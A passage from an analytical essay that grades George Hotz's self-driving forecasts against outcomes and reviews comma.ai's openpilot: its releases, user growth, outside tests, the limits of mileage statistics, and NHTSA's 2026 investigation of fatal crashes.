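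The fleet drove an extra 620,000 miles in about six weeks, or more than 14,000 a day. Twenty cars would each have had to drive over 700 miles a day, so the fleet must have grown well beyond its size in June. It was still tiny compared with Waymo's, which TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put 200 million miles ahead.

Whether comma.ai is "one to two years behind" Tesla depends on which Tesla milestone starts the count. Taken literally, the milestone is Level 5, which a robotaxi service confined to certain cities doesn't reach. The count therefore hasn't started, and comma.ai can't be late until Tesla reaches Level 5, if it ever does.

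If the milestone is instead the first public ride in a Tesla with nobody supervising from inside the car, which happened in January 2026, comma.ai would have until January 2028 to offer the same. The forecast would still be open in December 2026, but it would look unlikely to come true, because openpilot remains at Level 2. Hotz said in 2019 that Level 4 would need new hardware, and in 2020 that he didn't want to take on liability and would stay at "level two forever".

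The second definition is useful for measuring progress, but it isn't what Hotz said. The fair grade for his forecast is "undecided", and he deserves little credit for it because its starting date depends on another company.

### The ten-year remark of 2024

In late 2020, Hotz gave a date for the industry to solve self-driving. Fridman asked whether it would take five, ten or fifty years, and Hotz settled on "the later part of the 2020s". Earlier in the conversation, he had defined the goal as replacing the human driver with a system that could go anywhere a person can, at least as safely, quickly and comfortably. That definition is Level 5 with some extra requirements, and his forecast gives the industry until the end of 2029 to meet it.

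On 13 February 2024, Hotz posted on X: "Full autonomy is 10+ years away. Tesla is a profitable company. Waymo is not." In a follow-up, which Torque News reproduced along with the post, he said he expected "limited scope" automation, such as "eyes off driving on highway", in under ten years. He wrote that a fully autonomous car "needs to be a general agent", and he expected human-level AI of that kind in less than twenty years.

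The post gives a lower bound, so only full autonomy before February 2034 would prove it wrong. Waymo's present service doesn't prove it wrong if "full autonomy" means driving anywhere. The highway forecast was easier. Honda had already sold a Level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams, and Waymo began carrying public riders on freeways without a driver in November 2025.

If "full autonomy" means the same thing as the solution he described in 2020, his two dates can't both be right. A little over three years after the first forecast, the earliest date he would accept was at least four years later than his previous deadline. Changing his mind was reasonable if he had learned that the problem was harder than he thought, but anyone grading his forecasts has to count the 2020 and 2024 ones separately.

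The longer timeline also weakens one of his arguments against Waymo. According to TubeGraph's summary, he considered Level 4 a poor business because Level 5 cars would arrive too soon. If Level 5 cars are more than ten years away, Waymo has at least that long to earn back its investment.

### Musk, Brooks and Christiano

In December 2015, Elon Musk estimated that complete autonomy was about two years away, the boldest of the dated forecasts. Tesla's first unsupervised rides in Austin, even if they count as complete autonomy, came eight years after that deadline. Hotz's August 2017 forecast of at least three years was later and vaguer, but it was correct.

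Rodney Brooks, a roboticist and co-founder of iRobot, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He expected a restricted driverless taxi service in a major American city no earlier than 2021, close to what Hotz later said about Chandler. He expected a service that picks people up and drops them off wherever they like, even within a limited area, no earlier than 2032. Waymo has offered that to anyone in San Francisco since June 2024, so Brooks was about eight years too pessimistic, unless Waymo's reliance on remote staff disqualifies it. Hotz shared much of this pessimism but was vaguer. His claim that "No one's close" has no date and doesn't describe the service that would prove it wrong.

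The AI researcher Paul Christiano erred in the other direction. From 2016 onwards, he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. He lost, and reviewed the bets in his 2023 LessWrong post *Self-driving car bets*. Waymo had passed ten cities by September 2026, so his forecast was at most a little over three years early. It was more optimistic than anything Hotz said about robotaxis after 2017, and much easier to grade. Hotz's even-money offer to bet against Level 5 by 2022 was safer, because Level 5 is much harder to achieve than ride services in ten cities.

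## The claim that driving will be solved gradually, and what openpilot shipped

comma.ai's main argument about self-driving is that cars will come to drive themselves through a series of products that are each useful enough to sell, rather than through one release that suddenly replaces the driver. It calls these products "shippable intermediaries". Unlike Hotz's dated forecasts, this claim has no deadline, but openpilot has been out for ten years, which is long enough to see whether its releases have been heading towards a car that needs no supervision.

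### Where the claim comes from

Hotz was already taking this gradual approach in 2016, when he planned to sell what he called a fancy cruise control. The seven-step plan of 2017 made the approach a strategy, in which supervision would end on one stretch of road after another.

By 2024 the company was also arguing that partial self-driving is worth building because people will pay for it, whereas overambitious self-driving companies had failed over the previous decade. The company has outlived several richer rivals, and Hotz's talk at COMMA CON 2025 was titled "Outwit, Outplay, Outlast", which is also the motto of the television contest *Survivor*.

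The business argument has held up fairly well. comma.ai was profitable in 2020 and still sells devices in 2026, while Cruise, backed by General Motors, has stopped running robotaxis. Waymo is the obvious exception, because its owner was rich enough to wait.

The engineering argument is that a Level 2 system can keep improving until nobody has to watch it. Hotz hasn't always held to this. The 2017 plan ended at Level 4 or 5, but in 2020 he said comma.ai would stay at Level 2 forever.

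Google tried a gradual route early and gave it up. Around 2013 it had employees test a motorway driver-assistance system, and in-car cameras filmed some of them napping or putting on make-up at speed. The company concluded that people stop paying attention once a system works well enough for them to relax, and it went straight to developing cars without drivers. If Google was right, each improvement to a supervised system's software also makes drivers less attentive, so the overall effect could make driving safer or more dangerous.

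### What each release changed

| Date | Step | What the car could newly do | What the driver still had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | First release | Keep its lane and its following distance, on certain Hondas and Acuras | Everything else, including building the device |
| January 2020 | comma two | Check the driver's attention with a camera, in a finished $999 device | Watch the road, though hands could leave the wheel |
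| July 2022 | End-to-end steering becomes the default | Steer without relying on lane lines | Watch the road and handle junctions |
| November 2022 | Optional end-to-end speed control | Slow and stop for traffic lights and stop signs, unreliably | Check every light and sign |
| August 2025 | Version 0.10 | Drive with a model trained in a learned simulator | Watch the road at all times |

The other devices mostly changed the cameras and computer rather than what the driver had to do. comma.ai announced the comma three in August 2021, the comma 3X in July 2023 and the comma four in November 2025. openpilot remained at Level 2 in versions 0.11.0 (March 2026) and 0.11.2 (October 2026).

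The biggest technical change was the move to end-to-end driving, which took much longer than the table suggests. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (2018) described openpilot as "alpha quality" and found that it still relied mainly on the car's radar to judge the distance to the car ahead. Openpilot had always predicted the path a human would take, but it steered by that path only where the lane lines were unclear.

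The reason is a well-known weakness of learning by imitation. Recordings of good driving contain almost only cars that are already well placed in their lane. When a model trained to copy them makes a small error on the road, it ends up somewhere the recordings don't cover, makes a larger error, and drifts out of the lane. To fix this, comma.ai had to train the model in a simulator, where it could make mistakes and learn to recover from them. The company first offered steering trained this way as an option in March 2021 and made it the default 16 months later.

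That simulator also had faults, because it estimated the depth of each point in a recorded scene and redrew the scene from a slightly different position. Reflections have no sensible depth, and a recording doesn't show what is hidden behind objects such as parked vans. comma.ai therefore built a replacement in which a neural network generates the video. In 2024 the company said it intended to ship a driving model trained in the new simulator by the end of that October. The full change reached the regular release with version 0.10, about ten months late.

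Speed control advanced more slowly than steering. In 2024 the standard mode still worked much like ordinary adaptive cruise control, and the end-to-end version remained an experimental option. 快科技's *999美元自己装一套智驾出事了！Openpilot涉5起事故致3死 NHTSA立案调查* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that openpilot works on any road at up to 90 mph but can't recognise traffic lights or stop signs, probably because it is describing the standard mode.

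In February 2022 comma.ai announced on Twitter that a comma three would drive its staff to Taco Bell, a fast-food chain, by the end of the year. The car had to be a stock production model running open-source code, and there could be no disengagement. This was an exemplary forecast because it set a deadline and clear conditions for success. The company says it met the goal on time. One successful trip is weak evidence of reliability, though, because the staff could try as often as they liked. comma.ai released the navigation feature behind the trip in 2023 and later withdrew it because it was slowing down work on speed control.

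Openpilot has improved in steps, each of which customers could use. Drivers went from having to hold the wheel to only having to watch the road, and openpilot became able to handle poorly marked roads. The 2017 plan had promised that its sixth step would let drivers stop watching on a single stretch of motorway, but none of the steps that openpilot shipped let them do that anywhere.

### How many people use it

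Growth is the easiest part of the record to measure, but nearly all the figures come from comma.ai. Two security papers that used openpilot as a test case, *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System* (2022) and *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems* (2023), repeat the company's numbers for those years. For 2026, TechRadar's *The NHTSA investigates Comma’s self-driving kit after a string of crashes* gives the number of car models, and 汽车商业评论 took the number of cars and the mileage from the company's website.

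| When | Supported models | Users or cars | Total miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | Certain Hondas and Acuras | 99 users | Over 1 million, including ordinary driving |
| April 2022 | Over 150 | Over 1,500 monthly users | Over 40 million |
| July 2023 | Over 250 | Over 10,000 users | Over 100 million |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 350 | Over 30,000 cars | Over 400 million |

The rows measure slightly different things, so the growth rates between them are rough, but the fleet has grown about 300-fold since Hotz counted 99 users. In 2024, openpilot drove more than half of the miles covered by cars with a comma device. That is good evidence that the product is useful, which is half of what "shippable intermediary" means.

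### Outside tests

Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, published the best-known outside assessment of openpilot in November 2020. It compared openpilot on a comma two with 17 systems from carmakers and ranked openpilot first. *VSRQ* (2023), a paper on measuring vehicle safety risks, gives openpilot's score as 78.

Besides the driving itself, Consumer Reports rated how well each system kept the driver engaged, how easy it was to use, whether it made clear when it was safe to use, and what it did if the driver stopped responding. A camera that watches the driver's face helps a lot in such a test. The ranking is strong evidence that openpilot was among the best supervised systems of its day, and it bears out, four years late, Hotz's claim of parity with Tesla's Autopilot. It doesn't show how openpilot would have performed without supervision.

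Two years later, in *Level 2 Autonomous Driving on a Single Device*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) examined whether a $999 device with one camera could do what comma.ai said. The company had published openpilot's code but not its training process or most of its data, so the researchers rebuilt the driving model and trained it on public data. They tested their model and comma.ai's on recorded drives, in simulation and on real roads. They concluded that a cheap device can provide most Level 2 functions, and they credited the end-to-end design. This confirms the company's claim about its product, which was also for Level 2.

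In April 2024 a team drove a 2017 Toyota Prius with a comma 3X from the east coast of the United States to the west in 43 hours and 18 minutes. openpilot drove 98.4% of the way. If the route was about 2,800 miles, then people drove about 45 miles of it and the car averaged roughly 65 mph, so most of the trip must have been on motorways. Missing one hazard in 2,800 miles would barely change openpilot's share of the driving, so the percentage doesn't show how much of the trip it could have driven safely alone.

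In the most recent test, *Lao Siji* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a shipped openpilot model in 433 short scenes, using a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. A run scored zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or strayed at least four metres from its route. openpilot scored zero in 247 scenes, or 57%. It kept its lane and followed the car ahead but could not turn at intersections, and most of its zero scores came from leaving the road or the route.

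The test was somewhat unfair to openpilot, which doesn't take a route as an input and isn't sold for turning at junctions. Several research systems designed for full driving tasks did about as badly or worse. But a Level 4 car in a city has to turn at junctions, and openpilot was far from being able to do that in the year comma.ai passed 400 million miles.

The researchers' next experiment supports the claim that driving will be solved gradually. They left openpilot's vision network unchanged, gave the model a route to follow, and retrained a small part of it on its own mistakes in the simulator. Failures fell from 247 to about 35. The final round of training took about one hour on a single graphics processor, and the whole process took about 36 hours. The product comma.ai had shipped for motorway cruising evidently already contained most of what the car needed to see the road. But the retrained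 model still failed in about 8% of short scenes, which is far too often for a car with nobody at the wheel.

### What 400 million miles can prove

The 2017 plan relied on statistics to show that openpilot was safer than a human. A short calculation shows how many miles that would take, and so whether the growth in mileage has been enough.

Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a rounder and slightly stricter figure than the 2016 death rate used earlier. A system exactly that dangerous would have an e^(−N/100) chance of driving N million miles without a fatal crash. That chance is 37% at 100 million miles, so a clean record could easily be luck, but it falls to 5% at about 300 million miles. If a system drives that far without a fatal crash, we can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that it is no more dangerous than human drivers.

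openpilot's total is above 300 million, but its record is not clean. NHTSA is investigating two fatal crashes of cars with comma devices. If both count against openpilot, the same method requires about 630 million miles instead of 300 million.

Even a billion miles without a crash would not show that the software is safe on its own, because a driver was supposed to be watching the whole time. If the software alone would cause a fatal crash every million miles, and alert drivers prevented 99 out of 100, the fleet would have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. That is the same rate as ordinary drivers, but the software without supervision would be 100 times as dangerous. More supervised miles would not separate the software's contribution to safety from the driver's. Waymo's driverless miles don't have this problem, since nobody in the car can brake.

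The mileage evidence has smaller problems too. Drivers choose when to switch openpilot on, and they are likely to do so on motorways, where the American death rate per mile is roughly half the average for all roads. comma.ai has also replaced the driving model many times, so miles from 2021 are evidence about software that few people still run. And if the 400 million miles include those that people drove themselves, openpilot drove considerably fewer.

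### The federal investigation of 2026

On 21 September 2026 NHTSA opened Preliminary Evaluation PE26007 into the comma three, comma 3X, comma four and openpilot, covering an estimated 30,000 devices. The agency cited five crashes in which cars hit stopped or slow-moving vehicles in their own lane. Two of the crashes killed a total of three people, and four injured a total of 11 others.

The agency learned of the crashes from mandatory crash reports, a consumer complaint and contacts with police. According to Lambert, the agency has found that the device was powered on or engaged in several of the crashes, and an initial review of the data suggests that openpilot "may not have adequately detected or responded to" the vehicles ahead. The agency also quoted comma.ai's advertising, including the promise that openpilot can drive for hours without intervention. Carscoops' *NHTSA Is Probing An Aftermarket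 Self-Driving Device After Three Deaths* (2026) reports that the agency will also examine the safeguards for such cars.

Press reports describe three of the crashes in some detail:

- In September 2025 a 2020 Honda Accord hit the vehicle ahead at about 82 mph on a Missouri motorway, causing serious injuries. Honda, citing a police report and court papers, said the driver had set the cruise control to 80 mph and fallen asleep.
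- In February 2026 a 2022 Toyota RAV4 hit an empty police car in Ascension Parish, Louisiana. The police car was standing in the left lane with its warning lights on. Two passengers in the back of the Toyota died.
- In July 2026 a 2021 Toyota Corolla hit a stopped car at about 56 mph near Mona, Utah.

Stationary vehicles are a well-known weakness of driver assistance systems. Radar receives echoes from signs, bridges and barriers as well as from stopped cars, so cruise-control systems have traditionally ignored much of what isn't moving. comma.ai warns that stationary vehicles in the lane can impair openpilot's performance, and that it deliberately limits how hard openpilot can brake. Adaptive cruise control typically brakes at no more than about 3.5 metres per second squared at motorway speed. At that rate, a car doing 80 mph needs about 180 metres to stop, more than twice as far as in an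 emergency stop. Unless the camera recognises the stopped car very early, the driver has to brake.

The Missouri crash is therefore the most troubling for the gradual approach. If the driver was asleep and openpilot was steering, either the driver-facing camera failed at its main task or the system's response was too weak. 汽车商业评论 points out that the response depends on the car. Openpilot may be able to slow the car if it also controls the speed, but if the factory cruise control does, openpilot can do little more than sound a warning or stop steering, and neither will stop the car while the driver is asleep.

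But nobody has established that openpilot was steering in Missouri. A device can be on without controlling the car, and the factory cruise control may have been setting the speed. The same uncertainty applies to the other crashes until NHTSA examines the data for each one. Lambert found reports of four of them in the agency's public data but not the fifth. IT之家 could not match the second fatal crash, which must have killed one person, to a specific accident.

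It is also unclear whose software was running. comma.ai lets customers install modified versions of openpilot, known as forks, and it told NHTSA in its report on the Louisiana crash that the device appeared to be running third-party software. Press reports identify this software as FrogPilot, a popular fork. *NHTSA Investigates Comma AI Openpilot After Fatal Crashes* (Castillo, 2026) reports that NHTSA wants to know whether other drivers were also using forks. comma.ai forbids developers from weakening the driver monitoring or the limits on steering and braking, but this doesn't guarantee that every device complies.

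The company could still be at fault if the car was running a fork. FrogPilot's developers bear much of the blame if their own changes caused the crash, but any fault in a driving model or braking routine they copied unchanged would also be in the official version. Investigators need good logs to tell which happened. In a March 2026 report on crashes involving Ford's driver assistance, the National Transportation Safety Board (2026), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, criticised the lack of any federal requirement for such systems to record data.

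Neither comma.ai nor Hotz had answered TechCrunch's requests for comment by late September, according to IT之家. A preliminary evaluation can end without action or lead to a deeper engineering analysis and then a recall. None of the ten newest investigations NHTSA listed on 2 December, which were opened between 23 October and 19 November, was an engineering analysis of comma.ai's products.
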